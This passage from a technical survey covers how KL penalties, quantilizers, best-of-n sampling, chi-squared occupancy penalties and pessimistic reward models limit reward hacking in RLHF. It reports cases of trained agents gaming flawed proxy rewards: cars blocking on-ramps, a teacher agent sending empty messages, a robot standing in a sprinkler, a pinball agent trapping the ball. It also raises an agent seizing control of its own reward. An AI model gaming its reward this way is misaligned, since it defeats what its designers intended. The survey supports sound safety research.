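The Bayesian reading describes the optimal policy, but training may stop well before reaching it. To check this, Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward and approximated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training samples, their policy earned significantly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. A neural network may also be unable to represent the optimum exactly. Korbak and colleagues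 acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain the observation that reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence throughout training.

### How likely a harmful output can become

Suppose one output would do serious harm, and the reference model produces it with probability $p = 10^{-6}$, or once in a million answers. The reward model mistakenly gives it a high score. How often could the trained model produce it?

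If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst case is that the harmful output earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The optimum then gives the harmful output a probability of

$$\frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, so the probability of the harmful output is $0.0220/1.0220$, or about 2.2%. With $\beta = 0.05$, $e^{20}$ is about 485 million and the probability is 99.8%, so the penalty gives no protection. The change is abrupt because $\beta$ is in the exponent. A policy that always produces the harmful output diverges from the reference policy by $\ln(1/p) = 13.8$ nats. The penalty for this is 1.38 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is more than the possible gain in reward, but only 0.69 at $\beta = 0.05$, which is less.

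The harmful output reaches a probability of 50% when its reward exceeds that of all the others by about $13.8\beta$. With $\beta = 0.02$, a difference of 0.28 is enough. Repeated training has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$ if the result of each round becomes the reference for the next. For example, two rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ on the same reward have the same optimum as one round with $\beta = 0.05$.

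These figures hold only at the optimum. A limit on the total KL divergence gives a bound for any policy that respects it, however training went and whatever the rewards were. Let $m$ be the probability that the new policy gives the harmful output. Treating all other outputs as one group can't increase the divergence, so a policy within $K$ nats of the reference satisfies

$$K \ge m \ln\frac{m}{p} + (1-m) \ln\frac{1-m}{1-p}.$$

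The right-hand side contains $m \ln(1/p)$. It also contains $m \ln m + (1-m)\ln(1-m)$, which is never below $-\ln 2$, and a small positive remainder. Dropping the remainder and rearranging gives

$$m \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

This is $1.693/13.816$, or about 12%, for 1 nat and about 77% for 10 nats. Solving the first inequality numerically gives slightly lower limits of 9.5% and 76%.

A limit of 1 nat on the divergence from the reference policy could still let a harmful output with a one-in-a-million probability become 95,000 times more likely. The divergence is an average over outputs, so a single output can account for nearly all of it. With a limit above 13.8 nats, the policy could produce the harmful output every time. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes discarding training runs that ended above 20 nats, because larger divergences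 had tended to come with repetitive reward hacking. Such a limit may catch broken text, but it cannot prevent a rare harmful output from becoming common.

Developers who can measure the harm can also include it in the objective. *BSO* (2026) subtracts a safety cost $s$, scaled by $C$, from the reward, which changes the factor in the optimum to $e^{(r - Cs)/\beta}$. With $C = 1$ and a safety cost of 1 for the harmful output, the cost cancels the output's mistaken reward, so in the example above its probability stays at one in a million for any $\beta$. But this works only if the cost function detects the harm, and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is most needed when it doesn't.

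### Quantilizers

A different rule limits each output separately. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 paper on quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The trusted distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action.

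With $q = 1\%$, the agent could draw 10,000 outputs from the reference model, keep the 100 with the highest reward and choose one at random. An output's probability rises by a factor of at most $1/q$, because the quantilizer discards 99% of the probability and scales up the remaining 1% by 100. The harmful output's probability therefore stays at or below one in ten thousand, even if it has the highest reward.

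The same argument bounds total expected harm, however many different harmful outputs there are. If output $y$ has a cost $c(y) \ge 0$, then

$$\sum_y Q(y)\, c(y) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, c(y),$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. A 1% quantilizer does at most 100 times as much expected harm as the reference, and nobody needs to know what the costs are. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee earns more expected utility.

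The divergence of a 1% quantilizer is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could produce the harmful output with a probability of up to 38%. The risk therefore depends both on how far the policy is from the reference and on whether it spreads its departure over many outputs or concentrates it on a few.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, whereas optimizing hard might select only rotten ones. It also warns that reducing $q$ will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If 1% of the reference model's outputs are harmful, a 1% quantilizer may produce only harmful outputs. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to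 have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also requires that whatever the proxy reward omits is mostly harm, or at least that unmeasured benefits are limited. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 100. These effects cancel out on average for the demonstrators, but if the proxy reward happens to favor the harmful half, the quantilizer gets the harm without the benefit. When unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

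Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Each quantilizer was trained to imitate the demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward.

| Task | Flawed reward | What the designer wants | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Being far to the right | Finish quickly | 901 |
| One-legged hopping robot | Leaning forward | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
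| Video pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers did better than this on the designer's true measure, but only the hopper, with $q = 1\%$, improved substantially on a clone of all the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the clone.

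The poor result on pinball is odd because pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. One likely reason is lack of data, since the best 1% of 380 games is about four games. A clone of a few demonstrations also only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem. Carey's experiments support using demonstrations to prevent reward hacking more than they support quantilizing in particular.

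### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler method, which needs no further training, draws $n$ outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It can return the harmful output only if that output is among the $n$ samples, so the probability of returning it is at most $np$. With 100 samples, the limit is again one in ten thousand.

Best-of-100 and a 1% quantilizer therefore have the same worst-case factor of 100. But if no two outputs have the same reward and each is rare, the quantilizer's outputs rank on average at the 99.5th percentile of the reference's outputs by reward, slightly above the 99.0th for best-of-100.

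Researchers often compute the divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference model as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 3.6 nats for 100 samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is only an upper bound. For example, if the reference model chooses between two answers with equal probability, drawing more samples makes the better one nearly certain, but the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, even though the formula grows without limit. Comparisons that rely on the formula can therefore overstate how far best-of-$n$ moves from the reference.

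The table lists the highest probability that each restriction allows for the one-in-a-million output.

| Restriction | Maximum probability |
|---|---|
| Optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, rewards from 0 to 1 | 2.2% |
| Optimum with $\beta = 0.05$, rewards from 0 to 1 | 99.8% |
| Total KL of at most 1 nat | 9.5% |
| Total KL of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total KL of at most 10 nats | 76% |
| Quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ | 0.01% |
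| Best of 100 samples | 0.01% |

These are worst cases, in which the reward model prefers the harmful output to everything else. Best-of-$n$ and quantilizers have much better guarantees, but they need many samples for every answer and can't find outputs the reference model almost never writes. A trained policy needs only one sample per answer and can move much further from the reference model.

### Total and per-token divergence

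All of these bounds use the divergence between whole outputs. A language model writes one token at a time, and the total is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the new policy writes:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token sounds negligible, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 10 nats.

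Suppose a harmful output depends on 20 tokens, each of which the reference model would choose half the time. The reference model then produces that output with probability $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million. A policy that always chooses all 20 tokens produces it every time, but has only doubled the probability of each token, which is a KL divergence of 0.69 nats per token. If the answer has 480 other tokens whose probabilities don't change, the average falls to 0.028 nats per token.

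Quantilizers have the same weakness if they work token by token. With $q = 50\%$, a quantilizer that ranks whole answers can at most double the probability of the harmful output, to two in a million. One that keeps the better half of the probability at every token can double it 20 times. The guarantee applies to whole plans only if the trusted distribution is over whole plans.

### Errors in estimating the penalty

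Nobody can compute the total divergence exactly, because there are too many possible texts. Training programs estimate it from texts that the policy writes. If $\ell = \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled text or token, the three common estimators are

$$K_1 = \ell, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad K_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell.$$

$K_1$ follows directly from the definition, but it varies a lot and can be negative for a single sample. $K_3$ has the same average, never goes negative and usually varies less.

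The penalty can be wrong even when the estimate of the divergence is accurate. Training needs the gradient, which is how fast the divergence changes as the policy changes. A change in the policy affects both the estimate for each sampled text and how often the policy writes that text. Software that simply differentiates the estimate accounts for only the first effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports this error in several open-source projects and papers. It also reports programs that ignore how an early token changes the context in which the model chooses later ones.

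The errors depend on the estimator and on whether the program adds it to the reward or to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Adding it to the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, accounts only for changes in how often each text appears, while adding it to the loss accounts only for changes in the estimate itself. In the earlier example, the policy picks a dangerous action half the time, and the reference picked it once in a thousand. The divergence is 2.76 nats, and it rises at a rate of 6.91 nats per unit of probability added to the dangerous action.

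| Estimator | Average value | Gradient when added to the reward | Gradient when added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 2.76 | 6.91 | 0 |
| $K_2$ | 9.78 | 19.07 | 6.91 |
| $K_3$ | 2.76 | 4.91 | 2.00 |

Placing $K_1$ in the reward or $K_2$ in the loss is correct, although $K_2$ gives the wrong value for the divergence itself. Placing $K_1$ in the loss does not pull the policy toward the reference on average. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, popularized placing $K_3$ in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, $D(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$.

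This matters for safety because the opposite divergence gives almost no weight to outputs that the reference almost never produces. In the example, if the reference had picked the dangerous action once in a million times, the gradient would still be 2.00, whereas the correct gradient would double to 13.8. For a single decision with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward of 1 for the harmful output only, the correct penalty limits that output's probability to 2.2%. With $K_3$ in the loss, if training finds the output at all, its probability would settle at about 90%, where the pull of the penalty, $\beta/(1-m)$, equals the reward.

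In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested these choices by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 math problems, using coefficients from 0.05 to 1. $K_1$ in the loss made training unstable at several settings. $K_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every setting. $K_3$ in the loss was stable but did worse than $K_1$ in the reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 64.0% of 500 math problems with the correct gradient and 61.3% with $K_3$ in the loss. On college physics questions, which were not part of the training, the scores were 50.8% and 42.9%. Adding the estimator to both the reward and the loss worked about as well as $K_1$ in the reward. This also gives the correct gradient, as the last row of the table suggests, since 4.91 and 2.00 add up to 6.91. Shah and colleagues measured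 accuracy, not harmful outputs, so the effect on safety remains a mathematical prediction.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that only $K_2$ gave stable training on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Using $K_3$ in the loss made the gradient spike. This result probably differs from Shah and colleagues' because the method applies the estimator to whole texts, where $e^{-\ell}$ can become very large, while they applied it to one token at a time.

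Large training runs often use samples from an older version of the policy to save time. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the gradients of all three estimators are then biased unless the program reweights the samples, though $K_2$ usually has the smallest bias. Shah and colleagues also trained on samples from policies up to ten updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty. Both $K_1$ in the reward and $K_3$ in the loss stabilized it, and $K_1$ in the reward again gave better scores.

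## Where a KL penalty fails to prevent harm, and proposed repairs

Even a correctly computed KL penalty only limits how far a policy moves from its reference. This may not prevent harm if the policy can exploit errors in the proxy reward without moving far, or if a few of those errors are enormous. The penalty may also fail if the reference policy allows behavior its demonstrators would never show, or if small changes in action add up to very different outcomes. Researchers have proposed a repair for each problem.

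### Too much optimization of an imperfect reward

A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments, so its scores are less reliable for outputs unlike the ones people judged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as training moves toward such outputs. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these comparisons, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

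The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy model and the optimization method. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that value of $d$, where the divergence, $d^2$, is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak. If the gold score peaks at 10 nats, for example, the gain is gone by about 74 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ using data up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

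More preference data and larger reward models reduced the problem. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. Stopping early helps if it happens before the gold score peaks. But developers who can measure only the proxy score see it keep rising, so they don't know when the gold score peaks.

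The same curve appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy on human preferences in a single step, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline.

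One possible repair is to match the permitted divergence to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Annotators compare $M$ pairs of answers, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. For a policy within $K$ nats of the reference, they prove that

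$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The two terms come from separate arguments:

- A policy within $K$ nats of the reference can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. The best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why reward initially rises with the square root of the divergence, which the Bayesian account of KL penalties left open.
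- The data say nothing about answers that nobody compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above average.

The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If $pM$ is about 11,000, divergence beyond 10 nats gains the policy nothing, and its reward can rise by at most 4.5 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises these limits only to 12.3 nats and 5.0 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

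The formula doesn't give developers a specific safe limit, because $p$ is an idealized quantity that they can't easily measure. It also concerns average reward, so it doesn't rule out rare harmful outputs becoming common. The bound levels off but never falls, so it doesn't explain why the gold score declined.

### Rare but enormous errors

Ordinary noise doesn't explain the decline either. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward keeps rising with the proxy.

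The result can be much worse when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential function does. Financial returns are a well-known example of a heavy-tailed quantity. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

Suppose the proxy reward overrates an output of the reference policy by more than $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. One in a billion of the reference's outputs is then overrated by more than 1,000. If a new policy produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise acts like the reference, its average proxy reward rises by about 15, because those outputs are overrated by 1,500 on average. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.15 nats.

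The exploit incurs a smaller KL penalty as the errors get larger. The table compares the exploit with a light-tailed case, in which the probability of an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$ and the same policy change raises the proxy reward by 10.

| Overrated by more than | Share of the new policy's outputs | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
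| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed proxy reward. For any reward and any positive divergence, some policy earns a higher proxy reward with a smaller divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a divergence close to zero can't earn much more of it than the reference policy does. The proof for normal rewards in the previous section doesn't apply here because it requires the average of $e^{tx}$ to be finite, and for heavy-tailed errors it is infinite.

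A KL penalty can work when the errors are light-tailed. If they are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker.

The theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as in some early experiments with human feedback. Once the proxy reward is very high, making rare hacks more extreme could raise it more than improving ordinary answers would.

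The simplest repair is to cap the reward, which rules out enormous errors. But a cap can create a new problem when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent whose profits and losses are capped has no incentive to take huge losses into account.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The first model's scores looked roughly normal on 30,000 random texts, and the second's looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a language model, though its results on random texts were ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the second model overrated. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the search covered only a tiny share of possible texts.

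Light tails are also not enough if the size of the reward model's errors depends on the quality of the output. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly. For mediocre answers, with quality between −1 and 1, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. But only about one answer in a billion scores above 6 because of its true quality, while about one in 800 does so because of noise. Selecting the highest scores therefore yields mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains the decline in the gold score, since the reward models they examined appeared to have light tails.

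### A reference that only imitates a trusted actor

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is safe. In practice, it is usually a model trained to imitate people, and a policy that stays close to this model may still act differently from those people.

Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so by the usual measure the imitation is excellent. An agent that acts exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

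*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gap remains even for an ideal imitator with an enormous amount of data. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrator's actions. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler explanations start with more weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

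The theorem concerns the first time that some event $E$ happens. From then on, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator, however safe the demonstrator was. The proof constructs this policy:

1. Take any program that might describe the demonstrator. Modify it so that it acts as before until $E$ happens and then pursues nearly maximal reward.
2. The modified program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$, which is enough to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for. Its initial weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
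3. Until $E$ happens, both programs make the same predictions, so the data can't favor one over the other.
4. When $E$ happens, the imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. Switching to it costs at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats.

If 20 extra bits are enough, the KL divergence is at most 13.9 nats, however long the agent pursues reward. The agent can also imitate the reference until $E$ happens, which leaves its whole KL budget for the switch.

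More demonstrations help very little, because some fairly simple events will still never have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because getting it would require the agent to take control of its own reward. The agent must also be capable enough to find such a strategy. Solomonoff induction is also an idealization that no computer can carry out exactly.

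To test whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, wrote the student's replies and was also the teacher's reference model. After each reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the student sounded.

The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a strategy with a high reward, and a stronger one kept it from learning at all. They then built a policy whose total divergence over the 256-token conversation couldn't exceed a fixed limit, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

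The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with an empty message too, which the reward model rated as neutral, with a score of 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more replies, each with its own reward. The agent with a KL budget of 20 nats switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. Both agents used most of their budget within the first few messages. After that, staying silent added almost no KL divergence, because a text predictor assigns high probability to a silent conversation staying silent.

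Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts in pairs. It rated the original model's behavior better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the reference model but more than 10 nats from the people that model imitates.

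Doubling the length of the conversations without changing the total KL budget halved the allowed divergence per token. Empty messages remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch to silence.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator toward a simple behavior that its demonstrators would rarely show, while incurring only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the claim that strategies for earning nearly maximal reward are generally simple. The behavior observed in the experiment, silence, was also unhelpful rather than dangerous.

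Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a repair. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. The table shows an invented example with three equally plausible models of a person cleaning an office.

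| | Mop | Sweep | Unplug the camera | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Model 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.03 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

An agent that always unplugs the camera would have a KL divergence of 3.4 nats from the ordinary imitator, but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

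The guarantee requires the imitator's initial set of models to include the true demonstrator. With a cautious enough setting, the true model stays in the plausible set forever with high probability. The imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. Requests for help become rare, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

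Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. Several neural networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. They also admit that penalizing radically inhuman behavior could limit superhuman ability. They expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but not the best performance possible.

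### Similar actions with very different outcomes

Even when the reference policy is trustworthy, an agent can choose nearly the same actions and end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies this problem for proxy rewards that have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Average speed, for instance, is a good proxy for short commutes when cars drive as people do. But when the researchers trained a few autonomous cars to maximize average speed, those cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

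A common form of KL penalty compares a policy's action probabilities with those of a reference policy in each state and averages the differences over time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any penalty of this kind, even one with a different divergence or scaling, there is an environment where some policy improves on the reference policy's penalized proxy reward but earns less true reward.

The proof relies on small changes that add up over many steps. Suppose a robot should stay in a room that it can't reenter after leaving. At each step, it has a 1% chance of leaving under the reference policy and a 2% chance under a new policy. The chance that it has left after 100 steps is 63% under the reference policy and 87% under the new one, but the divergence at each step in the room is only 0.004 nats. If the chances per step are 0.01% and 0.02% and the task lasts 10,000 steps, the robot's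 overall chances of leaving are almost the same as before, but the divergence per step is 100 times smaller. A proxy that mistakenly rewards leaving can easily outweigh such a small penalty.

Summing the divergences over the whole task prevents this shrinkage, since the total is about 0.17 nats in both cases. But that total is still small for such a large change in outcome.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies, with later steps counting for less, are called the occupancy measure, $\mu$. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

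$$\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

Chi-squared grows with the ratio of the frequencies, whereas KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. If the reference produces a harmful output once in a million answers, a limit of 1 on $\chi^2$ caps the new probability at 0.1%, compared with 9.5% for a KL limit of 1 nat. Chi-squared also stops the exploit with heavy-tailed errors described above, because as the overrating grows from 100 to 10,000, $\chi^2$ rises from about 10,000 to a million, while the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02 nats.

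The penalty comes with a guarantee. Let $\tilde{G}$ be the gain in proxy reward over the reference and $G$ the gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. If the new policy avoids everything that the reference never does, then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}\Big).$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the penalty is 0.6. A policy that raises the proxy reward by 0.8 standard deviations must then raise the true reward by at least $(0.8 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25$ standard deviations. If this lower bound is negative, the true reward may have fallen. In some environments no policy makes the bound positive, even though better policies exist.

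Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a neural network that learns to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the reference's. They tested the method in five environments with flawed rewards:

- The traffic simulation rewards average speed, but the true goal is a short total commute.
- The pandemic simulation sets lockdown rules, and the proxy ignores the political cost of some decisions.
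- The glucose simulation gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin.
- The tomato garden is a small grid in which a robot waters plants. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered.
- The chatbot learns from a small reward model, and a larger one measures its true performance.

The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

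| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

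Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its reference policy. The KL penalty on actions prevented the worst results but allowed little or no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations. With the occupancy penalty, the glucose agent achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would bring, but the pandemic agent achieved only a small part, perhaps because much better policies behave very differently from the reference.

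These figures use the best strength for each kind of penalty, chosen by the true reward, which developers normally can't measure. The occupancy penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice of strength should matter less.

For a chatbot that writes a single answer, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The chatbot's small gain in the table therefore comes only from replacing KL with chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ when language models hold long conversations or use tools, because the models' actions then change an outside world that can respond in many ways.

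### Correcting the reward instead

A KL penalty also rules out good policies that are far from the reference. If the reward model gave low scores to outputs it couldn't judge, the penalty might be unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes online posts.

One proposed repair starts by training an ordinary reward model on human preferences. For each post, it samples 64 summaries, finds the one with the highest score, and adjusts the reward model to lower that score relative to a typical summary's. The reward model must also keep predicting the human preferences correctly, which prevents it from giving everything a low score. After many rounds, summaries that earned high scores without support from the preference data should no longer score higher than typical ones.

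The researchers then trained policies on both reward models, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Preferred to the human summary | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 nats |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 nats |
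| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model produced disastrous summaries, while training against the pessimistic one produced good summaries. A large divergence is therefore not harmful in itself. But the best policy was barely better than the one trained the usual way with a KL penalty, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty can be replaced than that removing it brings a large benefit.

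Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ sampling with the pessimistic reward does about as well as best-of-$n$ sampling with any other reward whose outputs the preference data cover well. Best-of-64 sampling moves at most 3.2 nats from the model that supplies the samples. The policy trained in the experiment moved 114 nats from the reference, and the theorem doesn't cover policies like that.

The method also seems unlikely to catch rare harmful outputs. If a harmful output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, it appears in a set of 64 samples only 0.0064% of the time. The reward model would rarely lower that output's score directly, so it would have to learn from other examples that such outputs are bad. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, since they measured only the quality of short texts on two tasks with a small model.

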